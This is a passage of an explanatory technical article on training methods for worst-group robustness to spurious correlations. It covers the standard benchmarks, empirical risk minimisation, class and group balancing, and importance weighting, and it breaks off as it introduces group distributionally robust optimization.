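# Worst-group robustness methods for spurious correlations

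## Spurious correlations, groups and worst-group accuracy

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or online comments, into a fixed set of labels. Developers train it on labelled examples and usually judge it by its average accuracy, the share of new examples it gets right. If an incidental property of the input accompanies a label in most of the training data, a classifier can have high average accuracy by relying on that property while consistently mislabelling the examples where the usual pairing doesn't hold. Researchers call the property a spurious attribute, its statistical link with the label a spurious correlation, and a decision rule that uses it a shortcut. Worst-group robustness methods are training procedures that try to raise accuracy on the examples for which shortcuts give the wrong answer.

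*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes how networks that other researchers had trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the scans. Nobody controls how closely such tokens correlate with the disease, which is one reason why research on the problem relies on public benchmarks with a known spurious attribute. The most familiar benchmark is Waterbirds, a set of doctored bird photographs.

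### The background-only classifier

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The scenes show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set 95% of the birds of each kind stand in front of the matching scene, which gives 4,795 images in four very unequal parts:

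| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) gives these counts. Kirichenko and colleagues assign the same four numbers to the wrong groups, listing 3,498 waterbirds on water, and *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) makes the same swap. The original description confirms these counts, since its smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 images.

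A classifier that uses only the background would label every land scene "landbird" and every water scene "waterbird". It would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95.0%, but wrong on all 184 landbirds on water and all 56 waterbirds on land, so its accuracy on each of those two groups would be 0%. Average accuracy would not distinguish it from a classifier that uses only the bird and mislabels one image in twenty regardless of the background.

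### Definitions

Each example has an input *x*, a label *y* and a value *a* of the spurious attribute. A group *g* = (*y*, *a*) is the set of examples with the same label and attribute value. Waterbirds has two labels and two backgrounds, so it has four groups. Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are the majority groups, in which the attribute agrees with the label. The other two are the minority groups. The bird is the core feature, the property that determines the label in every group.

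An attribute is spurious only relative to a task, so no statistical test on the training data can determine which attributes are spurious. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that someone who wanted to classify pictures by habitat would have to treat the background as relevant and the bird's features as spurious.

For a classifier *f* and a test set with *n* examples, of which *n<sub>g</sub>* belong to group *g*, the accuracy on one group is

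$$\mathrm{Acc}_g(f)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)=y_i\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. The two summary figures follow from it:

$$\text{average accuracy}=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,\mathrm{Acc}_g(f),\qquad \text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{g}\,\mathrm{Acc}_g(f).$$

Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It picks the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the training examples, where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse:

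$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\left(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\right)=\arg\min_\theta\ \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta).$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number in group *g*, and *L<sub>g</sub>* is the average loss within that group. For Waterbirds, the second form gives the loss on waterbirds on land a weight of 56/4,795, about 1.2%, so a model can do badly on them while barely raising the overall loss. Nothing else in the objective favours the bird over the background, because the training data contain only images and labels, which don't specify what makes a bird a waterbird. According to the 2024 survey, ERM tends towards the shortcut when the shortcut is easier to learn or less noisy than the core feature.

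### What ERM does in practice

Real networks also rely on the background, though less than the background-only classifier does. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) used ERM to train a ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on the large ImageNet photo collection, on Waterbirds. It correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land and 96.3% of waterbirds on water, but only 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore 72.6%, while the paper reports an average accuracy of 97.3%.

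The Waterbirds test set has a different mix of groups from the training set. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds in the validation and test sets, so that the rare groups would have enough images to measure accuracy. A plain average over the test images would be about 86% for Liu and colleagues' network and 50% for the background-only classifier. Researchers usually compute the accuracy on each test group and then average the four with the training proportions as weights (73.0%, 3.8%, 1.2% and 22.0%), which gives 97.3% and 95.0% respectively. "Average accuracy" on Waterbirds therefore normally describes performance on data as skewed as the training set.

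ERM's low worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds comes mostly from the correlation in the training data, rather than from waterbirds in a forest being harder to recognise. Kirichenko and colleagues generated versions of the dataset with different degrees of correlation between bird type and background, and trained the same kind of network on each. ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% when backgrounds were assigned evenly, 73.8% at the usual 95% correlation, and 38.4% with no minority examples in training.

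### Three more benchmarks

Waterbirds is small and artificial. Researchers usually use three larger datasets alongside it, one of faces and two of text. The table gives the training counts from LaBonte and colleagues, and ERM's test accuracy on each group where Liu and colleagues report it.

| Benchmark | Group | Training examples | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | not blond, female | 71,629 | 95.1% |
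| | not blond, male | 66,874 | 99.3% |
| | blond, female | 22,880 | 89.1% |
| | blond, male | 1,387 | 47.2% |
| MultiNLI | contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 77.0% |
| | contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 94.5% |
| | entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 86.1% |
| | entailment, negation | 1,521 | 80.4% |
| | neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 81.8% |
| | neutral, negation | 1,992 | 67.9% |
| CivilComments | non-toxic, no identity | 148,186 | – |
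| | non-toxic, identity | 90,337 | – |
| | toxic, no identity | 12,731 | – |
| | toxic, identity | 17,784 | – |

In CelebA, the task is to classify whether the celebrity in a photograph has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender as the dataset records it. ERM averages 95.6% accuracy but classifies fewer than half of the blond men correctly. In the training set, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond. Unlike in Waterbirds, a classifier that used only the spurious attribute would therefore do best to predict the same label, "not blond", every time. The terms "majority" and "minority" also apply only loosely here, because women who are not blond go against the correlation but are the largest group.

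In MultiNLI, the classifier has to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The people who wrote the sentences often produced contradictions by negating something, so the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" in the second sentence became a cue for contradiction. Of the training pairs with such a word, 76.1% are contradictions. ERM has an average accuracy of 82.4%, and its worst group is neutral pairs with a negation, at 67.9%. ERM does better on entailments with a negation, even though they are rarer, so the smallest group is not always the worst one.

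CivilComments is a dataset of comments from online news sites, and the task is to flag the toxic ones. The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity. In the training set, 16.4% of comments that mention one are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest. The commonly used version comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that test models on data unlike their training data. It covers eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, ERM's average accuracy was 92.6%, but its accuracy on its worst group, toxic comments that mention Christians, was 57.4%.

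That low point is the minimum over 16 groups, one for each pairing of an identity with a label. The groups overlap, since a comment can mention both women and Muslims, and they leave out comments that mention no identity. *WILDS* splits each identity by label because two identities could have equal overall accuracy while the classifier wrongly flags harmless comments about one and misses abuse of the other. Many training methods need each example to belong to exactly one group, so Liu and colleagues trained their group-based comparison method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), on the four coarse groups in the table and scored it on the 16.

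Other papers also score on the four coarse groups, which makes CivilComments figures hard to compare. For group DRO, Liu and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 69.9% on the 16 groups, while LaBonte and colleagues quote 80.4% on the four. The training set-ups differ as well, so the 10.5-point gap may not reflect a real improvement. The 16-group score remains in use, for example in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026).

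Recent models still show these gaps. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports 56.5% accuracy on waterbirds on land and 44.0% on non-toxic CivilComments entries that mention Black identity.

### Limits of the measure

Worst-group accuracy is often measured on few examples. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so one photograph changes the score by more than half a percentage point. Sagawa and colleagues put the sampling error of their ERM result at 3.7 points. Training choices add far more variation. ERM scored 60.0% on the worst Waterbirds group in the standard set-up of Sagawa and colleagues and 85.5% in that of Idrissi and colleagues.

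Worst-group accuracy also measures only one kind of error. Every example in a group has the same label, so accuracy within a group is a form of recall, such as the share of blond men whom the classifier calls blond. It does not measure precision, the share of predictions of a class that are correct. If a classifier were right on exactly 90% of every CelebA group, then on the training counts it would call 1,248 blond men and 6,687 non-blond men blond, so only about 16% of the men it called blond would actually be blond. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets and found that, on the datasets they plotted, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class.

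### Four levels of supervision

Group labels record which group each example belongs to, and someone has to supply them. Methods differ in how many they need, and a comparison is fair only between methods that had the same labels. The labels can be on the training set, the validation set, or both. The validation set is a smaller dataset that developers use for tuning (choosing settings such as the learning rate and when to stop training). Some methods also fit part of the model to the validation set.

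| Level | Group labels on training data | Group labels on validation data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | group DRO |
| 2 | no | yes, for fitting and tuning | deep feature reweighting |
| 3 | no | yes, for tuning only | Just Train Twice |
| 4 | no | no | class-balanced last-layer retraining |

Group DRO uses the group label of every training example to find the group with the highest loss. Kirichenko and colleagues' deep feature reweighting trains a network by ERM without group labels, then fits a new final layer on half of the group-labelled validation set and tunes on the other. Liu and colleagues' Just Train Twice gives extra weight to training examples that a first model got wrong, and uses group labels only to choose hyperparameters. LaBonte and colleagues retrain the last layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each class, without using group labels for training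 or tuning.

The annotation effort falls quickly after level 1. CelebA has 162,770 training images and 19,867 validation images, and MultiNLI has 206,175 training examples and 82,462 validation examples. At level 4 the developer needs no group labels, but anyone who reports worst-group accuracy still needs them for the test set.

Papers categorize these methods differently. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses three tiers and puts deep feature reweighting in the same tier as Just Train Twice, although deep feature reweighting fits parameters to the group labels and Just Train Twice does not. *SAGE* (2026) instead places deep feature reweighting with group DRO. Whether a method fits parameters to the group labels matters most on Waterbirds, where the groups are far more balanced in the validation set than in the training set. A method that fits anything to the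 validation set therefore gets better data as well as more labels.

ERM's level on the scale depends on how it is tuned. It ignores groups in training, but Liu and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues both tuned their ERM baselines for worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, so their ERM results above belong at level 3. A developer without group labels could not have selected those models this way.

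### Choosing the groups

To define groups, a practitioner has to suspect a cue, record its value for each example, and then cross those values with the labels. The effort needed to record the values varies widely across the four benchmarks. In Waterbirds, the backgrounds are known because the researchers pasted them in. CelebA came with an annotation for gender. For MultiNLI, a script that searches for four words is enough. CivilComments needed several crowdworkers to read each comment and mark the identities it mentions.

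Several cues at once make the groups multiply. With *M* spurious attributes, the number of groups is

$$K=|\mathcal{Y}|\cdot|A_1|\cdot|A_2|\cdots|A_M|,$$

as Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, set out. Each further yes-or-no attribute doubles the count and thins out the smallest groups, so nobody can simply list every conceivable cue.

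Group DRO does not need an exact list of spurious attributes, because an attribute correlated with the true one can recover most of the gain in worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues ran it on CelebA with the gender annotation replaced by "wearing lipstick" and four attributes not particularly relevant to the task, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method had the gender annotation and 37.8% for ERM.

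Worst-group accuracy can miss a model's reliance on a spurious cue when neither the cue nor a proxy for it is used to define the groups. The 2024 survey describes a hypothetical dataset of bird photographs in which every waterbird picture has a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. If the test pictures followed the same pattern, a model that used only the signature would have 100% accuracy in all four Waterbirds groups, but it would misclassify waterbirds in unsigned pictures.

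Groups that are too coarse hide failures in a similar way. A group's accuracy is a weighted average of its subgroups' accuracies, so at least one subgroup does no better than the group as a whole. Dividing the groups more finely can therefore only lower the worst-group accuracy or leave it unchanged. In the CivilComments results in *WILDS*, the coarse group "non-toxic, identity" combines subgroups with very different accuracies. Models trained to balance toxic against non-toxic comments were 92.6% accurate on non-toxic comments that mentioned Christians and 72.2% accurate on those that mentioned Black people.

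Defining the groups around one identity did not solve the problem either. In response to that low figure, *WILDS* trained new models on four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions Black identity. Accuracy rose slightly on those groups but fell on some of the groups left out, including non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people.

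## Balancing the training data by class or by group

Because ERM weights each group by its size, the simplest remedy is to change the proportions of the training data. A developer can balance the classes, so that landbirds and waterbirds count equally, or balance the groups, so that all four combinations of bird and background count equally. Class balancing needs only the class labels already in the training data, but group balancing needs a group label for every training example.

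### Subsampling, upsampling and reweighting

Three common methods can each balance the training data by class or by group. Let *C* be the number of classes, *n<sub>y</sub>* the number of training examples in class *y*, and *K* the number of groups.

Subsampling discards examples at random, once, before training, until every class or group is the size of the smallest. The number of examples left is

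$$C\cdot\min_y n_y\ \ \text{(by class)},\qquad K\cdot\min_g n_g\ \ \text{(by group)}.$$

Upsampling keeps the whole dataset but changes how often each example comes up. Networks train on small batches of examples. To fill each place in a batch, the program picks a class or group with equal probability and then picks an example from it. The chance of drawing example *i* is therefore

$$p_i=\frac{1}{C\,n_{y_i}}\ \ \text{(by class)},\qquad p_i=\frac{1}{K\,n_{g_i}}\ \ \text{(by group)}.$$

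Reweighting draws all examples equally often and multiplies the loss on each one by a weight:

$$w_i=\frac{n}{C\,n_{y_i}}\ \ \text{(by class)},\qquad w_i=\frac{n}{K\,n_{g_i}}\ \ \text{(by group)}.$$

With the group weights, the group sizes cancel and the training objective becomes a plain average of the group losses:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{n}{K\,n_{g_i}}\,\ell\left(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\right)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_g L_g(\theta).$$

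Upsampling has the same objective as reweighting on average, because example *i* is drawn an average of *n p<sub>i</sub>* = *w<sub>i</sub>* times in *n* draws. Subsampling would also give the same model if data were unlimited. *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods* (Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar, 2024) proves that, in this limit, group subsampling and group reweighting have the same best solution for any loss function and any data distribution.

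Reweighting and subsampling differ when data are limited. Welfert and colleagues bound the squared error of the fitted parameters for a linear model with *p* features. The bound shrinks like *p*/*n* under reweighting, but only like *p*/*n*<sub>min</sub> under subsampling, where *n*<sub>min</sub> is the size of the smallest group. In their simulations, subsampling did worse at very small sample sizes, and the gap closed quickly as the data grew.

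The names vary between papers. Idrissi and colleagues use "reweighting" for what is here called upsampling, and other papers call subsampling "downsampling" or "subsetting".

### The Waterbirds numbers

The table applies the formulas to the 4,795 Waterbirds training images. The class-subsampling figures for landbirds are expected values, since the draw is random.

| Group | All data | Class subsampling | Group subsampling | Class weight | Group weight |
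|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1,057 | 56 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 56 | 56 | 0.65 | 6.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 56 | 56 | 2.15 | 21.4 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 56 | 2.15 | 1.13 |
| Total | 4,795 | 2,226 | 224 | | |

Group balancing removes the correlation, since each kind of bird then appears equally often on land and on water. Subsampling, however, keeps only 224 images and discards the other 95%. Reweighting keeps them all, but each waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land, so the model depends heavily on the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land.

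Class balancing does not remove the spurious correlation. In the Waterbirds dataset, the background still matches the bird in 95% of the images after class subsampling. Subsampling raises the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% of the data to 2.5%, but lowers the share of landbirds on water from 3.8% to 2.5%. Landbirds on water are a minority group within the larger class, so subsampling cuts them from 184 images to about 56. Class reweighting lowers their share of the loss by the same amount but keeps all 184 images.

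In CelebA, class subsampling has the opposite effect. Blond men, the one very small group, belong to the smaller class, so subsampling keeps all 1,387 of them and raises their share of the training data from 0.9% to 2.9%. Whether class balancing helps the worst group therefore depends on which class that group is in.

Class balancing can also distort a model's output probabilities, because it makes a rare outcome look common in the training data. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026), a paper on a clinical heart-failure model, cites earlier findings that oversampling the less common outcome makes algorithms overestimate its risk.

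### Why weights lose their effect in large networks

Example weights matter most when a model can't classify every training example correctly, because they determine which mistakes add the least to the loss. A large network can often classify every training example correctly, which leaves no mistakes to trade off.

For linear classifiers, the effect of the weights disappears completely in the limit. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and the classifier predicts the sign of θ·*x*. The margin of example *i* is *m<sub>i</sub>* = *y<sub>i</sub>* θ·*x<sub>i</sub>*, which is positive when the prediction is correct. If some θ gives every training example a positive margin, the data are linearly separable. The usual logistic loss, ln(1 + *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>), is close to *e*<sup>−*m*</sup> for large margins. Doubling θ doubles every margin and lowers the loss further, so gradient descent, the standard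 training algorithm, keeps enlarging θ and never reaches a final value. Only the direction of θ settles. A weighted example contributes roughly

$$w_i\,e^{-m_i}=e^{-(m_i-\ln w_i)}$$

to the loss, so a weight acts like a fixed shift in the margin. The Waterbirds group weights of 21.4 and 0.34 correspond to shifts of 3.1 and −1.1. As the margins grow without limit, shifts of that size become negligible, and the examples with the smallest margins dominate the loss whatever their weights. The direction of θ tends to the maximum-margin classifier,

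$$\theta_{\mathrm{mm}}=\arg\max_{\|\theta\|=1}\ \min_i\ y_i\,(\theta\cdot x_i),$$

and no weights appear in that formula. Subsampling can still change the result, because it removes examples, including some that may have determined the boundary.

Daniel Soudry and colleagues had proved the convergence result for linear models. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether something similar happens in ordinary deep networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each and 17 class weightings from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) no clear relation remained. Models with different weights then agreed on 82% of test labels on average, while models with the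 same weights but different random starting points agreed on 78%. The 82% figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the randomness, but the weights evidently mattered little by then. Subsampling one of the classes did change the predictions.

L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, preserved part of the weights' effect, presumably because it stops the parameters from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and does not penalize large parameters, did not preserve it. Residual networks with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, also remained sensitive to the weights, for reasons Byrd and Lipton could not determine.

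The effect also takes a long time to fade. Developers typically fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four epochs, but in Byrd and Lipton's experiment the models with extreme weights took more than 100 to settle. Many practical training runs therefore end while the weights still affect the model. Later work supports this. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) analyses how weights affect how fast training converges on separable data, and a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found a strong early effect that faded.

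### Larger models and memorised minorities

Byrd and Lipton weighted classes and did not study spurious attributes. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) examined how performance on the worst group changes as models trained with group weights get larger. For CelebA, they varied the width of a small ResNet from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they took features from a fixed pretrained network, passed them through between 1 and 10,000 random projections, and fitted an unregularized logistic regression.

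Average accuracy rose with model size, but worst-group accuracy fell. On CelebA, the narrowest network reached 74.4% on its worst group, while networks wide enough to fit all the training data fell below 40%. On Waterbirds, the best result was 73.4%, with 90 projections, and models that fitted all the training data reached at most 57.6%. The best small models had worst-group training errors of 12.4% on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds. The large models made no training errors but did badly on new examples from the same groups, because they had memorised the minority examples using incidental details that don't carry over to other images. Without group weights, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size.

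The paper's explanation is that training favours whichever solution requires the least memorisation. On Waterbirds, a model that relies on the background has to memorise the 240 minority images. If the bird itself were a noisier cue, and a rule based on it got 10% of images wrong, a model that relies on the bird would have to memorise about 480, so training would favour the background. Group weights don't change either count, but group subsampling leaves only 224 images, of which the background rule gets 112 wrong and the bird rule about 22.

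Simulations supported this account. Sagawa and colleagues generated 3,000 synthetic examples, 90% of them in majority groups, with a spurious feature much less noisy than the core feature. The best small model had a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, compared with about 45% for the largest models. Larger models stopped doing worse when Sagawa and colleagues removed the spurious signal or made the groups equal in size.

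They also proved a version of the argument for linear models. The maximum-margin classifier is the one that separates the data with the smallest parameters. The squared size of the parameters needed grows with the number of minority examples if the model uses the spurious feature, and with the size of the whole dataset if it uses only the core feature. When at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples are in majority groups and the spurious feature is clean enough, a sufficiently large model misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group. Those conditions are far more extreme than in Waterbirds, so the theorem shows that the mechanism can occur, but not how strong it is on real data.

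In the experiments, subsampling reversed the trend, so larger models did better on the worst group as well as on average. On CelebA, a large network trained on a group-balanced 3.4% of the data reached 84.9% accuracy on its worst group and 88.9% on average. The best small network trained on all the data with weighted examples reached 74.4% and 88.7%. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives another theoretical reason why subsampling helps. For a maximum-margin classifier on data with heavy-tailed noise, where extreme values are fairly common, discarding examples until the groups are equal in size lowers the worst-group error.

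### What balancing achieves after careful tuning

Large networks can still benefit from upsampling or reweighting if developers regularise them strongly or stop training early. Idrissi and colleagues measured how well balancing works under those conditions. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the image benchmarks and BERT on the text benchmarks. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random hyperparameter combinations and ran each one five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test sets.

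| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Class subsampling | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Class upsampling | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group upsampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |

Both forms of group balancing gained about five points over ERM on average, which left group subsampling only 1.7 points behind group DRO. Class upsampling gained 2.7 points without using group labels in training, and most of that gain came from CivilComments. Class subsampling did worse than ERM on average, and Idrissi and colleagues advise against it.

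The MultiNLI column suggests how noisy these comparisons are. The dataset's three classes are almost equal in size, so class subsampling removes only 309 of 206,175 examples, yet it scores 2.7 points below ERM. Balancing can hardly explain that gap. Variation between runs and chance in the hyperparameter search are more likely causes, and they could also account for other differences of two or three points in the table.

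Group balancing also trailed group DRO by the most on MultiNLI, where group DRO reached 78.0%. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, so the shortcut helps on a small part of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing overcorrects for such a mild correlation. Group subsampling would keep 9,126 examples, or 4.4% of the dataset.

Subsampling was much less sensitive to regularization than upsampling. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization and no early stopping, group upsampling's mean fell by 12 points and group subsampling's by 1.5. On Waterbirds, the best group-upsampling runs stopped after 3 of the 360 epochs on average and used a very strong parameter penalty, while the best group-subsampling runs continued to about epoch 175.

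Upsampling resembles subsampling when training stops early. In three epochs of 4,795 draws each, a group-balanced sampler draws each waterbird on land about 64 times but never draws about 36% of the landbirds on land, so the network trains as if those images had been discarded.

Group subsampling was also the fastest method to tune. Its median time per epoch was 5 minutes, compared with 33 for group upsampling and 39 for ERM. Both group-balancing methods were fairly insensitive to hyperparameters. On every dataset, their five best combinations were within 2.7 points of each other, whereas the five best for class upsampling on CivilComments ranged from 52.6% to 68.3%.

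Idrissi and colleagues tuned the balancing methods and their ERM baseline on group-labelled validation data. When they selected models by average validation accuracy instead, the means for ERM and the four balancing methods fell by 10 to 24 points.

### Class balancing in long fine-tuning runs

Developers without group labels cannot tune so carefully, and class balancing can then fail badly. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned newer pretrained image networks (ConvNeXt-V2) on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments. They used standard hyperparameters and trained without early stopping until the models fitted the training data almost perfectly.

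On CelebA and CivilComments, the datasets with the most unequal classes (5.7 to 1 and 7.9 to 1), class upsampling and class reweighting raised worst-group accuracy early in training, but it then collapsed to a level no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the minority group within the smaller class. In CelebA that group is blond men, and the network trains on their photographs repeatedly. Well-tuned early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse, which helps explain why Idrissi and colleagues obtained good results with upsampling on the same data.

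Class subsampling avoided the collapse on CelebA and was the best of the class-balancing methods there. On Waterbirds it lowered worst-group accuracy, as expected given that it cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to 56. LaBonte and colleagues therefore consider class subsampling useful unless the larger class contains a small minority group, a more favourable view than Idrissi and colleagues took. Checking for such a minority group requires at least a rough idea of the groups.

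Their own proposal, mixture balancing, discards examples from the larger class until the classes reach a chosen ratio, then upsamples the smaller class until the two are balanced. On Waterbirds, a ratio of 2 to 1 would keep all 1,113 waterbirds and 2,226 landbirds, including about 111 landbirds on water backgrounds. Training would then draw each waterbird twice as often as each landbird, compared with 3.3 times as often under ordinary class upsampling.

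The mixture did best on Waterbirds, with 81.1% at a ratio of 2 to 1 against 79.9% for upsampling, and on CivilComments, with 77.6% at 3 to 1. Plain subsampling remained best on CelebA, at 74.1%. The Waterbirds gain is small and rests on three runs per method. Choosing the ratio did not require group labels, since selecting by worst-class accuracy gave the same ratio as selecting by worst-group accuracy on all three datasets.

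The same experiments qualify the earlier finding that larger models are less accurate on the worst group. With a suitable form of class balancing, larger pretrained models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points even among models that fitted every training example. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, larger models did no better on the worst group, or did worse.

More recent work also chooses the balancing method to suit the dataset. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* balances groups that an algorithm has inferred. It uses weighted losses on Waterbirds, where subsampling would leave only around a hundred images per group, and subsampling on CelebA, where the weights on rare groups were large enough to destabilise training.

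### When equal weights are not the best

Inverse-frequency weights make every class or group count equally in training, but that does not guarantee equal accuracy on new data. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, point out that standard weights ignore the variance that weighting adds. When data are limited, heavy weights on a few examples make the fitted model vary more from one training sample to the next. They found that choosing the weights to balance this variance against bias improved accuracy when they refitted only the last layer of a network.

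Limited data can also call for weights more unequal than the standard ones. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the best weight for a simple case: a linear classifier with squared loss and two classes whose features follow bell-shaped distributions. Let π<sub>+</sub> be the share of the rarer class, π<sub>−</sub> the share of the other, and δ the number of features divided by the number of training examples. The weight on the rarer class, relative to the other, that minimises the error on the worse class is

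$$\tilde\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta},\qquad \delta<2\pi_+.$$

The first term is the standard inverse-frequency ratio, and the second grows as data become scarcer. If the rarer class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per feature, the standard ratio is 4 but the best ratio is 7. When δ exceeds 2π<sub>+</sub>, no finite weight can equalise the two errors.

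In this setting, reweighting gives a lower worst-class error than subsampling. In the same example, with the class means four standard deviations apart, the formulas give 5.5% with the best weight and 9.1% with subsampling. Sagawa and colleagues found the opposite in their large networks. The results differ because the model here has too few parameters to fit every example, so reweighting still affects the fitted model and discarding data only adds noise.

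Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting via Influence Functions*, let an algorithm learn a separate weight for each example. They train a network by ERM on 90% of the training data and then refit only its last layer on the other 10%, repeatedly adjusting the weights. To decide which weights to raise, they use half of the group-labelled validation set as a target and calculate how its loss would change if example *i* had slightly more weight:

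$$\frac{dL_{\mathrm{target}}}{dw_i}=-\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{target}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_i.$$

Here ∇<sub>θ</sub> is the gradient with respect to the last-layer parameters, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. If the result is negative, increasing the example's weight lowers the target loss. The algorithm emphasises the target groups with the highest losses. The other half of the validation set is used to pick the final model.

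The resulting worst-group accuracies were 92.9% on Waterbirds, 87.0% on CelebA, 78.5% on MultiNLI and 71.7% on CivilComments, a mean of 82.5%. Deep feature reweighting, which balances the groups and uses the same number of group labels, averaged 81.5% but did better on CelebA. In the best models, the total weight differed between groups on every dataset, and examples within a group also received very different weights.

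This is evidence that high worst-group accuracy does not require equal group weights, but it does not isolate the effect of unequal weights, because the two methods fit the last layer to different data and Qiao and colleagues also vary the weights within groups. Their method also lowered average accuracy. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, interpret the same results as showing that equal group balance may not give the best achievable accuracy but often comes close.

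Errors in the group labels also weaken equal weighting. If a random 5% of the Waterbirds background labels were wrong, the group labelled "waterbird on land" would contain about 53 of the 56 real ones and another 53 waterbirds that were on water. Half of the extra weight would then go to images that reinforce the shortcut. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, showed in theory and experiments that with enough errors, both subsampling and reweighting fall back towards the worst-group accuracy of ERM. Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2025), in *Fairness-Enhancing Data Augmentation Methods for Worst-Group Accuracy*, also stress that both methods rely heavily on well-labelled groups, and compare the best accuracy each can reach when labels are noisy.

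## Minimising the loss of the worst group

Balancing fixes each group's weight before training, even if a small group turns out to be easy and a large one hard. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) revises the weights during training, giving more to whichever groups currently have the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues adapted the method to large neural networks, and it is now the usual baseline for methods that use group labels. The trained classifier doesn't need group labels for new inputs, because it never takes the group as an input.

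### From the worst mixture to the worst group

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) drops the assumption that future data will resemble the training data. The developer chooses a set 𝒬 of distributions that the model might face, and training looks for the parameters with the lowest loss under the least favourable of them:

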